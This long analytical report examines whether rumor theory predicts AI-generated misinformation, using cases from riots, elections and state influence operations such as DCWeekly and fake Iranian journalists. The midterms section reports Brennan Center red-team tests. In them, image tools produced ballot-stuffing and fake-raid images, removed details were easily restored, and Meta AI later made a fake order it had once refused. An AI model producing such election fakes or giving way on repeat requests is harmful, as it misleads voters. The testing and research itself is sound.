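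But the watermark showed only where the picture came from. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of AI-made images that people have taken as evidence, warn that such signals cannot verify whether an event took place. The prosecutors had said they had no information, which is weaker than saying nothing happened. Two days later Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote in *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) that no official reports confirmed the attack. Someone who believed Rizet's police source could still believe the story without the photo.

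Nothing clearly stopped the fake image from spreading. The account that first posted it deleted it, but Summers was still debunking it for Australians on October 26, because a man in Australia had used it in a video about the riots and called the scene humiliating for Western civilization.

The case also fits a little less neatly than the table suggests. Demand for news about the riots was generally being met. According to IsraelInfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье*, right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and elsewhere cited the photo even though there were plenty of real, horrifying pictures from France. Only the story about the elderly couple lacked evidence. Hundreds of unconfirmed stories probably circulate on a night of riots, with officials silent about nearly all of them. A forecaster using the law would have expected fakes about the riots, but to single out the elderly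 couple, they would have had to follow the rumors and notice that a television channel had just broadcast a vivid one with no pictures.

### Where officials had left a question open

The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead at a university in Utah on September 10, 2025. The next day, the FBI published blurry surveillance photos and asked the public to identify the person in them. People ran the photos through AI tools to sharpen them. These tools can't recover facial details the camera didn't record, so they fill in plausible ones. The result looks like better evidence than the original but contains no more information about the person.

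This matches the prediction that most fakes answer a question officials have left open, since the FBI had in effect asked the public to identify the person in the photos. Many of the people who posted sharpened versions presumably wanted to help, which would make those versions misinformation rather than disinformation. They could still have led to a false accusation, as guesswork did for the missing student in Boston. Police arrested a suspect that night, and officials answered the question by naming him the following morning. The total reach of the sharpened photos is hard to establish because so many people made their own.

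The case also complicates the advice to speak early. If the FBI had published nothing, nobody would have had a photo to sharpen. Partial disclosure may reduce rumor overall but still give forgers something specific to work on. The Liverpool police description had a similar effect when some people noticed that it covered "the man arrested" and not the driver.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denounced it as fake. But under Slovak law, the media and politicians were supposed to stay quiet about the election for the last 48 hours, so the denials got less coverage than they would have a week earlier. The moratorium ended with the vote, when the recording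 also lost most of its purpose.

A forecaster could have known the dates of the two-day moratorium months ahead, which makes this the most predictable gap in the table. It is less clear that this was the kind of gap the theory describes. Few Slovaks had been asking whether Šimečka was buying votes, and the moratorium limited responses to the recording but did not raise that question. Šimečka's party finished second, about five points behind, and nobody can say how much of that margin, if any, the recording caused. Spread and harm need to be judged separately here, because many people could have heard the recording without changing their vote.

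### Where the fake created the question

At nine on the morning of May 22, 2023, nobody was wondering whether the Pentagon was on fire. A forecaster would have scored the subject zero for ambiguity, so the law would have predicted no rumor. Around ten, Twitter accounts, including one with Bloomberg's name and a paid verification badge, posted an image of black smoke beside a building that looked roughly like the Pentagon. The S&P 500 stock index fell by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes. At 10:27 the local fire department wrote that there had been no explosion.

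From ten o'clock onward, the law works quite well. The claim was very important, people had no means of checking it, and it faded once a trusted body answered. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) mentions thousands of shares before the debunking. The Paris post probably spread much further, although shares and views are different measures. The gap was half an hour here and nearly two days for the Paris post, which may be part of the reason, but one pair of cases can't show that.

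The Irish case has the same structure. Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* reports that three days before the October 2025 presidential election, a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Voters had no reason to doubt that she was running until the deepfake appeared. Connolly was able to deny the story herself, did so quickly, and won the election.

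Donovan's objection that people create ambiguity by talking applies to both fakes in an extreme form. In the feedback model, R = (i × b) / (1 − i × k), rumor is zero if b, the ambiguity in the facts, is zero. These fakes raise b from outside. The law can't predict when someone will do that, so a forecaster needs a different kind of clue for invented events. The Slovak and Irish fakes both appeared within three days of a vote, when a correction had little time to spread, so the number of days left before the deadline might predict such fakes better than any measure of public doubt. Two elections are only enough to suggest the idea.

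In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, which the Newswav article also reports, just 3 percent of UK respondents said they found it very easy to tell a real online video from an AI-made one. If the rest rely on others to tell them, an official answer matters even when officials had no reason to speak beforehand.

### Where the facts were already clear

The image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket spread in March 2023 and reached millions of people, many of whom took it for a real photo. It answered no open question, nothing depended on it, and the Vatican was not withholding information on the subject. Importance and ambiguity were both close to zero, so the law predicts almost no rumor. Journalists and users identified the image as AI-made within days, and by then people were knowingly sharing it as a joke.

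Another case from the same month allows a rough comparison. Donald Trump had announced that prosecutors in New York were about to arrest him, and they had not confirmed it. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, made pictures of the imagined arrest with Midjourney, the image generator also used for the Pope, and told his followers how he had made them. Others shared them without that explanation, as later happened with the Paris couple. Importance, ambiguity and official silence were all high, so the law predicts far more rumor about Trump's arrest than about the Pope's jacket. Yet both sets of pictures reached millions, and the law's ranking is correct only if we ignore how funny the jacket was.

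A defender of the theory could correctly say that the Pope image was never a rumor by this report's definition, because people didn't pass it on as news that mattered to them. Shibutani also allowed for stories that people pass on for fun without believing them. But a theory that excludes such cases is little help in forecasting which AI images will fool people.

The London march is harder to reconcile with the theory because the event was important. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, examined an image of the "Unite the Kingdom" protest of September 13, 2025, which Lead Stories had also investigated and judged to be AI-made. The march was thoroughly documented, with thousands of real photos available, so the fake filled no gap in what people knew. The BBC reported between 110,000 and 150,000 people and 26 injured police officers. The account associated with the image,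 which X has suspended, used the name of a real journalist. It had also posted footage of a burning church in Wales with false claims that blamed Pakistani migrants, so its agenda predicts its posts better than the state of the evidence about the march does.

The Beirut case falls somewhere in between. In the autumn of 2024, while Israel was bombing the suburbs next to the city's airport, people shared synthetic scenes, listed by Wu and colleagues, of aircraft landing at an airport on fire. The airport was open and planes really were landing with smoke nearby, so the fake exaggerated something true. Travelers had good reason to wonder whether it was safe to fly, but a burning runway was not a plausible answer, and a call to the airline would have settled the question. Allport and Postman would call the flames sharpening. In their laboratory, sharpening happened over several retellings, but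 someone using an image generator can sharpen a scene in one step.

### Important events with few notable AI fakes

The theory also fails if important, unclear events attract no fakes. The 2023 riots in France are a partial example. They spread to other cities after a police officer shot dead a 17-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, at a traffic stop outside Paris in June. Many people cared intensely, and it was often unclear what was happening from night to night.

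People made AI images of these riots. *Dystopian photo of Eiffel Tower amid riots in France is AI generated*, from the Indian fact-checker BOOM, describes one that shows a figure with three legs. Another showed President Macron sitting in front of a fire, and had a little over 55,000 views when Sellers (2023) reported on it in *Viral Photo Of Emmanuel Macron Sitting In Front Of Fire Is AI-Generated*. But the false content that spread widely was mostly miscaptioned. A TikTok compilation of old, unrelated clips that purported to show lions and gorillas loose in Paris passed 3.8 million views, according to EDMO BELUX, the Belgian and Luxembourg branch of a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. EDMO's *Exaggeration, racism and xenophobia characterize disinformation on the demonstrations in France* describes a concert crowd in Mexico that people presented as protesters in Nanterre,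 and BBC Verify's *False posts about French riots spread online* describes a miscaptioned still from a French film.

The zoo compilation had about 70 times as many views as the Macron image. The comparison is unfair to the image because people posted it around Bastille Day, more than two weeks after the shooting, when interest had fallen, and because TikTok and Twitter count views differently. Still, the gap suggests that a forecast of false content in general would have done well in 2023, and one limited to synthetic media badly.

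By October 2026 AI images could match the reach of old clips. The couple's photo passed 3 million views within two days, although miscaptioned footage was still circulating. *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* (Zaki, 2026) describes an exceptional wave of false content that included scenes filmed in Albania, and *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* (Lee and Summers) reports the same mixture of AI-made and old material. In both years the riots created demand for dramatic pictures, and people met it with the tools they had. This is close to what Simon and Altay would expect, with AI changing how people make fakes more than how many the public wants. Two riots can't confirm it, especially since one grew out of economic protest and the other out of a police killing.

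Old footage gives the theory a little support. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people shared a video from Syria as though it showed an Iranian drone tangled in power cables. According to EBU Spotlight's *Old and AI-generated content circulates amid Middle East conflict*, the same video had circulated with a false story in April 2024, during an earlier escalation between the two countries. The clip was available all along, but it came back when the subject was again both important and unclear. Since the content had not changed, the timing can only reflect demand or a campaigner who was watching for that demand.

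Events that drew no notable fakes are much harder to find. When nobody forges anything about an important, confusing event, fact-checkers have nothing to write about, so their archives hold no record of it. The Liverpool parade crash is one of the few candidates for an event without notable AI fakes, since the best-documented false post about it used a genuine TikTok video.

### The 112 British items

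*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced by the charity Full Fact with the University of Westminster, covers 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content from between January 1, 2025 and March 31, 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. People in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times. The researchers used a model from an earlier four-year project to judge whether each item gave people a substantively false understanding and whether it could lead to particular kinds of harm.

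| Judgment | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantive potential for a specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| No potential, or very limited potential | 66 | 58.9% |

Even in this set, which fact-checkers assembled, many of the seriously misleading items carried little prospect of specific harm. Only 46 items were judged potentially harmful, so at least 48 of the 94 seriously misleading items, or just over half, were not.

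The possible harms fall into eight fields, including social unrest and vigilante violence, scams, damage to health, and shifts in political attitudes. Full Fact counts 39 outcomes that could have affected much or all of society, ten that could have affected a particular group, eight that could have affected individuals generally, and one aimed at a specific person. That makes 58 outcomes for 46 items, so some items must have had more than one. The researchers judged what an item could cause or might have contributed to, and these judgments do not measure how often harm followed.

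As it stands, the collection provides little evidence about rumor theory, because the researchers did not rate importance, ambiguity or official silence. Some items would not suit the theory anyway, since a scam that uses a fake celebrity to sell an investment can work without a gap in the news. But someone could find when each of the 112 items first appeared and record whether officials had answered the relevant question by then. That would be a much larger test than eight incidents chosen for a table.

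### Why a collection of fakes has no hit rate

Even after that work, the 112 items could not show how often the theory is right. Full Fact calls them a snapshot and does not claim they are exhaustive. If they were a random sample of AI misinformation, the 41.1 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points, but they are not a random sample, and a margin of error does not account for how people chose them.

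Suppose a researcher collects 20 fakes and finds that 16 of them, or 80 percent, concerned important, unclear events. Whether that 80 percent is a success rate for the theory depends on how many such events there were.

| | Important, unclear events | Those with a fake | Other events | Those with a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 | 16 (16%) | 900 | 4 (0.4%) |
| World B | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |

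The theory is excellent in World A, where an important, unclear event is 36 times as likely as any other to attract a fake, and worthless in World B, where such an event is no more likely than others to attract one. Both worlds contain the same 20 fakes, so a collection of fakes can't show which world we are in. The researcher also has to count the events that attracted no fakes. World B is plausible because the news is mostly about important events that are not yet clear.

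A second distortion arises because fact-checkers find claims by following social media, the press and politicians, so they mostly see claims that have already spread. Suppose people make 100 fakes about important, unclear events and 100 about everything else. If fact-checkers catch 40 of the first group, because those spread, and 5 of the second, then 89 percent of the fakes in their archive will be about important, unclear events, even though people made equal numbers of both. A researcher using that archive would conclude that the theory forecasts which fakes people make, when it had only forecast which ones spread.

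Fact-checkers also choose claims because they think a false answer would do damage, so importance helps determine what enters the archive. They must be able to show that an item is fake, too. The Paris image came from a company that watermarks its output, so anyone could check it with a free tool. Wu and colleagues point out that people can run models with downloadable weights on their own computers, outside the controls that companies apply to their services. Fakes from those models may be harder to prove, so archives may underrepresent them.

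These problems also apply to trend statistics. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), a tally of fact-checks from around the world, found that 246 of 857 claims in January 2026 (29 percent) involved AI, with political figures the most common subject. Both are useful descriptions of what fact-checkers work on. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, which looks back on more than 750 pieces of work, reports a step change in the volume of AI misinformation that year. The change was probably real, given how much generation tools had improved. But better detection tools and greater interest among editors would also raise the share, and the archives don't show how much each of the three contributed.

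Wu and colleagues note that case reports do not measure how often incidents happen, so the three good fits among the eight incidents in the first table are not a success rate. The table includes these incidents because they became famous or illustrate a point, and a different author could pick eight that all fit.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would start with events and then look for fakes. Researchers could list every subject in one country whose search traffic reached at least twice its usual level in a given six months, which is a score of 0.5 or more on the scale 1 − b/s. The list would include dull subjects such as football transfers and storm warnings, along with riots and shootings. Raters would then score ambiguity and official silence using only what people could read in the first half hour. They should not know which events attracted fakes, though they may remember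 for famous events.

Researchers have to search equally thoroughly for fakes in every event, or they will find more wherever they look harder. One way is to check a random sample of posts with images or video about each event, regardless of how many views they have. If 1 percent of such posts are fake, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Because the sample could include fakes that failed to spread, researchers could measure production separately from spread. They should also count miscaptioned footage, which accounted for most of the visual misinformation in the French riots of 2023.

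The number of events a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If 40 percent of important, unclear events attract a fake and 20 percent of other events do, a study needs about 80 events of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If the rates are 16 and 8 percent, it needs about 260 of each. At 300 posts per event, those 520 events would produce 156,000 posts to check. Checking that many would have been impractical a few years ago, but software could now do most of the first pass, with people checking the posts it flagged.

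A cheaper design is the case-control study, which medical researchers use for rare diseases. Researchers would start with known fakes and match each one with an event from the same country and week that had similar search traffic but no known fake. If the events with fakes were consistently more ambiguous, that would support the prediction that ambiguity matters even when popularity is equal. The design still could not give a hit rate, and its sample would be skewed toward fakes that spread because fact-checkers prefer to check those.

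Neither design would catch the fabricated Pentagon explosion, because no event took place and search traffic was normal until the fake appeared. To include such cases, researchers would also need to draw up a fixed list of places, institutions and candidates and record how often people invent something about each. The useful predictors for that list are likely to be conditions such as an approaching vote.

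## Does the theory predict whom organised campaigns target?

Many people who spread fakes in breaking news were reacting to events, but someone who runs an automated campaign usually has a target before anything happens. A government may want a neighbor's president to lose an election, or a page owner may want clicks from a country where advertisers pay well. Importance and ambiguity describe an audience, so they can't explain why an operator picked one audience over another.

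Suppose an operator directs effort wherever w × i × a is highest, where w is how much the operator stands to gain from a target, politically or financially, i is importance and a is ambiguity. In this invented example, w is twenty times as high for Country A as for Country B. Importance and ambiguity might still explain when the operator acts.

| Country | w | i × a in a quiet month | i × a at an election | Effort in a quiet month | Effort at an election |
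|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Effort rises sevenfold in each country at election time, as the law predicts. But Country A attracts more effort in a quiet month than Country B does during an election. A forecaster who measured only importance and ambiguity would correctly predict when effort rises, but not which country attracts more of it.

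### Which countries?

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, keeps a large public record of state campaigns. For 2025, EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents of "foreign information manipulation and interference", its term for coordinated and deliberately manipulative activity, most of it legal. It attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China. It could not attribute the rest, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

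An election is close to an ideal case for rumor theory, because it matters to a whole country and nobody knows the result in advance. If importance and ambiguity determined which countries campaigns target, countries with elections should be targeted most. The table shows nine of the fifteen most targeted countries.

| Country | Incidents in 2025 | National election in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 112 | No |
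| France | 107 | No |
| Moldova | 94 | Yes |
| Germany | 71 | Yes |
| United States | 51 | No |
| United Kingdom | 36 | No |
| Armenia | 18 | No (June 2026) |
| Poland | 17 | Yes |
| Romania | 14 | Yes |

The two countries with the most incidents held no national election in 2025. Poland and Romania both elected presidents that year but had fewer than half as many incidents as Britain, which held no national election. Canada, Australia, Norway, Portugal and the Netherlands also held national elections in 2025, and none of them is in the top fifteen.

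Russia's agenda predicts the targets better. Russia is fighting Ukraine, France, Germany and Britain are among Ukraine's main supporters, and Moldova is trying to join the EU. Advertising income can't explain the ranking, since Moldova has about two and a half million people and drew more incidents than Germany, which has more than 80 million. But Russia's agenda doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since Poland and the Netherlands also support Ukraine, and Poland borders Ukraine. EEAS warns that its data are a selective sample and that its analysts don't cover every region or language, so some of these gaps may reflect where they looked.

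Armenia is the clearest case of an agenda determining the target. Its government had moved toward the EU, drafted a peace agreement with Azerbaijan without Moscow, and frozen its participation in a Russian-led military alliance. A Russia-aligned operation called Storm-1516 began targeting it in April 2025, fourteen months before the election. The stories closely resembled those about Moldova, accusing each country's leader of moral depravity, corruption, serving foreign interests, and losing the country's sovereignty to its neighbors. If unanswered local questions had determined the stories, they would presumably have differed more between two countries with different politics.

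Much of this material was in Western European languages rather than Armenian, Romanian or Russian, so many voters could not have read it. EEAS thinks the operators also wanted to turn other Europeans against the two governments. An Armenian election matters little to most readers in France, so the rumor law gives no reason to aim such stories at them.

### When they post

EEAS found that specific events, especially breaking news and elections, triggered nearly half of the incidents. Operators also used protests and riots to exaggerate disorder. These findings support the idea that importance and ambiguity affect the timing of incidents, but more than half of the incidents had no specific trigger.

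The networks also respond differently to events. Operation Overload, which mostly posts videos that impersonate news organizations and other bodies, is the most responsive. It produced more than 700 videos in 2025, with a peak of 20 in a day. It started months before large events such as the Moldovan election, and it covered breaking news up to 48 hours after it happened. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that copies the websites of outlets such as Der Spiegel, did not increase its output after major events.

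Official silence is unlikely to explain Overload's timing, because an operation that posts a day later will often post after officials have answered the main question. Police in Liverpool described the arrested man within two hours of the crash, and the fire department denied the Pentagon explosion in about half an hour. Overload is probably following attention, which also peaks around big events and lasts longer than most official silences. A researcher could check this by recording, for each of the 700 videos, whether officials had already answered the question it addressed when it appeared.

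AI makes constant posting easier. EEAS found signs of AI in 147 incidents in 2025, 27 percent of the total, up from 41 incidents the year before. Its analysts say operators now use AI to keep content circulating continuously, sometimes without a clear target. The Pravda network, for example, published about 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites, or roughly 100 per site. At the end of 2024 it added 26 sections for individual countries and regions, including the Basque Country.

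This fits the earlier cost model, in which cheaper fakes make minor subjects worth covering. It also makes it less useful to ask whom the largest networks target, because the answer is becoming "nearly everyone". Reach is still scarce, though, and EEAS judged that most of the operations it tracked failed to attract genuine engagement.

### Seven invented writers

An Iranian operation, by contrast, placed a few articles carefully. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is around six articles a month, whereas the Pravda network publishes 100 in less than 15 minutes.

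*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the placement worked. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. It suggested revisions, and once the operators approved them, it wrote a covering email to the editor. The operators also had it write a professional biography for one of the journalists, and they gave several of them social media profiles, so an editor who searched for one of these names would find what looked like a real career.

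The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran one column by the nonexistent Ervin B. Hoskins that warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. The column came through PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper for years, so the publisher didn't check who Hoskins was. Other articles appeared on the community pages of Daily Kos, where users can post without the editorial checks that staff writers face.

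Commentators have sometimes called the articles fabricated news, but Mina points out that an argument in them could be legitimate, because the deception was about who wrote them. This makes the case awkward for rumor theory. Readers already knew there was a war and could judge the opinions themselves. The byline was false, but it didn't answer a question readers already had, since they hadn't been wondering who Ervin Hoskins was.

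The timing could support either forecast. Output rose in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. The war made Iran far more important to Americans, as rumor theory requires, but it also gave Iran a much stronger reason to influence them. The themes suggest that Iran's agenda is the better predictor. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the operation's social media comments accused the United States of aggression, questioned whether Israel was a dependable ally and presented Iran as the victim. These themes would have suited Iran no matter how uncertain events were that week. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, likewise concluded that AI had improved Iran's tactics in the conflict without changing its strategy.

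Iranian interests were also visible before the war. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the company banned a likely Iranian operation for the second time in a year. Its accounts posed as local people and commented on politics in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Forecasters could have correctly predicted, without estimating ambiguity, that Iranian operators would keep commenting on American politics under false identities.

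Neither forecast would have picked a weekly newspaper in Florida. The operators seem to have chosen outlets that would publish an unknown writer, which importance, ambiguity and agenda don't capture. A list of outlets that accept outside columns through trusted intermediaries might have predicted the placements better than either forecast.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published the same day, describes a Russian operation that also borrowed credibility from real people. It ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, and according to The Straits Times, the evidence suggested that the think tank's local staff did not know they worked for Russians. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence local politics. The choice of Latin America is hard to predict from the law, because the war in Ukraine presumably matters less to people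 there than to Europeans.

### What changed when DCWeekly adopted AI

Most evidence about AI and propaganda comes from laboratories or from the companies whose products propagandists used. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is an independent study of DCWeekly, a site in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 20, 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from sources such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. From that date it used an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

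The researchers could date the switch because the site's operators carelessly published an article that day with a line stating that GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues collected almost everything the site had posted before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analyzed the 22,889 articles from April to November.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier part of the earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
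| Score for mentioning guns (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The site's output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared later output with that of the busier months before the slowdown, to avoid exaggerating the effect. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people.

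They also report that the site covered a wider range of subjects, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their software estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy of those shares, which is zero when an article is about a single topic. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is equivalent to a rise from about 1.3 topics per article to about 1.6 if they used natural logarithms. This measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site with 28 single-topic articles, each on a different topic, would score zero even though it covered all 28 topics.

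To test credibility, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults recruited online. The analysis included 880 of them. In both periods, reading an article made people agree more with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ratings of the site's credibility were almost identical (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1). The site therefore published much more without a measurable loss in quality, at least on this subject and among people who had agreed to read the articles. The survey didn't measure how many people would have found the site or stayed on it.

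A forecaster could learn little about DCWeekly's targets from the articles it published. Most of them were there to make the site look real, so someone who classified the 22,889 articles by subject might wrongly conclude that the operators cared about guns and crime. The site's purpose was to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media posts, some of them from members of Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

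Both forecasts would have included Ukrainian corruption. Russia wanted Americans to stop funding Ukraine, and instructions to the language model, accidentally left in some articles, called for a cynical tone about American support for the war. Americans also cared about the aid and couldn't easily see where it went, so the topic met the law's conditions. The law may help explain why the yacht story spread, but knowing who ran the site would have been enough to predict that the site would attack Ukraine.

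The operators estimated importance, one of the law's two terms, by having a language model score source articles, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. The model gave 75 to a story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, with a note that the story was important and could affect public trust. In the notes that Wack and colleagues quote, it never rated the other term, ambiguity, which is how unsettled the facts were. A campaigner who can automatically measure importance for thousands of stories a day may not need ambiguity to choose material.

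### Campaigns run for money

Commercial operators have no enemy to attack, so they should be more willing to go wherever the audience is. For example, someone in Sri Lanka ran a page that posed as an Australian news outlet. Rumor theory doesn't explain why they would write for Australians, but advertising income does, because advertisers generally pay more to reach people in rich countries.

Suppose that a rumor of strength 1 earns its maker 100 in Australia and 10 in Sri Lanka. An Australian rumor of strength 0.2 then earns 20, while a Sri Lankan one of strength 0.9 earns 9. The operator should choose Australia even when Australian news is dull. Within Australia, income depends on the strength of the rumor, so the operator has good reason to cover whatever Australians find important and unclear. Rumor theory could therefore predict the stories on a commercial page better than those of a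 state campaign.

The mass-produced severe-weather warnings of September 2026 are a harder case for the theory. A storm is important and its path is uncertain for days, but weather agencies publish forecasts around the clock, so there is almost no official silence. A forecast based on expected income would still pick the weather, because many people look it up and one template works for any town. Comparing the warnings with official forecasts would show which explanation is better. Ambiguity mattered if the operators posted mostly about places where the forecast was uncertain, but only audience size mattered if they posted just as often about towns with no storm nearby.

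Scammers also choose people by income. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. One network, whose members befriend people online and then defraud them, replied to a stranger's Facebook post with a message about golf, presumably hoping that golfers had money. The approach involved no news event or open question.

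Some commercial operators sell their services to states, so their accounts are poor evidence of what anyone wants to attack. EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that boosted posts from both Overload and Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned operation. Other accounts shared little from either operation, so the network had probably received a list of posts to promote. Storm-1516 also relied on influencers under contract. Fake accounts are in large supply. In 2025, European police arrested seven people over a network responsible for 49 million of them.

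Such a network's past posts reflect what its clients ordered, so they might predict next month's targets well if the clients stay the same but might not predict them at all if a new client starts paying. Some operators also mix politics with marketing. OpenAI (2025) described one that criticized France and the United States in French, praised Russia's role in Africa, attacked Ukraine in English, and occasionally asked ChatGPT for Google advertisements for its own news brand, Newstop Africa.

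### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 drew campaigners of every kind, and political advertisers made the most visible use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, or about $620,000 each. Most of that money presumably paid for distribution. Simon and Altay's point that reaching people costs more than making content applies even when AI has made production almost free.

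These advertisements are weak evidence about rumor theory. An AI-generated advertisement need not be false, and political advertisements usually name their sponsor. Predicting their targets requires little theory, since a campaign attacks its opponent and spends most where the race is close. The uncertainty in a close race is about who will win, not about the facts in the advertisement, so the spending does not show that campaigns target factual ambiguity.

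Researchers at the Brennan Center, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, tested what someone with no budget could do. Ahmed (2026) summarizes the tests in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. He and his colleagues ran them from February to August and partly repeated them in October. They presented six chatbots with false claims, drawing on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, although some made factual mistakes.

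Images, audio and video were much easier to get. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools left out the incriminating detail, but the researchers could easily restore it. When Runway replaced mail ballots with ordinary mail, Gemini put the ballots back on request. By October, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT, however, had improved and consistently drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes.

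The tests measured what the tools would make on subjects the researchers chose from the most common election falsehoods, so they don't show which fakes people went on to make. But they suggest that the tools' safeguards had little influence on the choice of target. If safeguards blocked some subjects and allowed others, forgers would tend to choose the permitted ones, and a forecaster could use the companies' policies as a predictor. When every subject is available, the choice depends on the campaigner and the audience.

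They also make an earlier forecast easier to fulfill. The University of Washington team expected rumors about immigration agents intimidating voters, and a fake raid on a registration drive comes close to illustrating such a rumor.

The state-backed operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 seem to have had broader aims than the vote. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators linked to China who posted an AI-edited picture of a data center and used invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to urge a YouTuber to cover US policy failures. OpenAI found that they exploited real worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centers, but had no meaningful reach beyond their own accounts. These worries fit the law quite well, because residents care about their bills and often can't find out how a new data center will affect them. But OpenAI has an interest in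 portraying opposition to data centers as foreign, and the operation also attacked OpenAI, so its account of the operators' motives deserves some caution.

False stories about voting could distinguish between the two forecasts better than any of these cases. Under the agenda forecast, claims about noncitizen voting should appear in every state where campaigners are active, whatever the local rules, while under the ambiguity forecast, stories should concentrate in states that count slowly and in races that remain uncalled for days. Researchers could count the stories in each state and control for how close the races were, which a fair version of the 2020 comparison would also require.

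### Rumors that divide

Robert Knapp's wartime classification of rumors suggests a different way to predict targets. Wedge-driving rumors, which attack a group on the teller's own side, made up about two-thirds of his 1942 collection. If a campaigner wants to weaken a country, the country's existing divisions may predict the campaign's subject better than the state of the evidence does.

Russian election campaigns fit this quite well. EEAS found that Russian operations followed the same three stages in several countries. The last column below compares each stage with Knapp's types.

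| Stage | What Russian operations did in 2025 | Closest type in Knapp |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the vote | Accused leaders of corruption, illness or serving the EU | Wedge-driving |
| During the campaign | Exploited immigration in Germany, refugees in Poland, and censorship and fear of war in Moldova | Mostly wedge-driving |
| Final weeks and election day | Attacked the integrity of the vote, and in Germany and Poland warned of terrorist attacks | Wedge-driving and fear |

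Hopeful rumors, which were also rare in Knapp's collection, are missing. The Pravda network's section for the Basque Country fits the same pattern, since it used regional identity to divide people. Iranian comments that Israel was an unreliable ally of the United States resemble the 1942 rumor that the Russians were greasing their guns with American butter, because both set allies against each other. Chinese operations fit less well. EEAS found that they mostly tried to dismiss criticism of China as biased, though they also circulated at least 50 AI-generated cartoons showing the EU as subordinate to the United States.

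The wedge rule predicts which subject a campaign will use within a country, but not which country it will target. Nearly every country, including those that drew few incidents, has a bitter argument about something. Like ambiguity, the rule can also become unfalsifiable, because an analyst can find a division behind almost any political story after reading it. EEAS analysts, who work for one of the targets, also decided for themselves which incidents aimed to divide people.

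A stricter test would rank a country's political issues before the campaign begins, first by how far apart supporters of different parties are in opinion polls and then by how unsettled the facts are. In Germany, immigration would presumably rank near the top of the first list. It might be lower on the second, because the government publishes detailed statistics about it. If operators' themes matched the first list more closely than the second across many countries, division would predict those themes better than uncertainty about the facts. The two lists will overlap, though, because an incident is more ambiguous to people who are already hostile to each other, as Knopf observed of the race riots of the 1960s.

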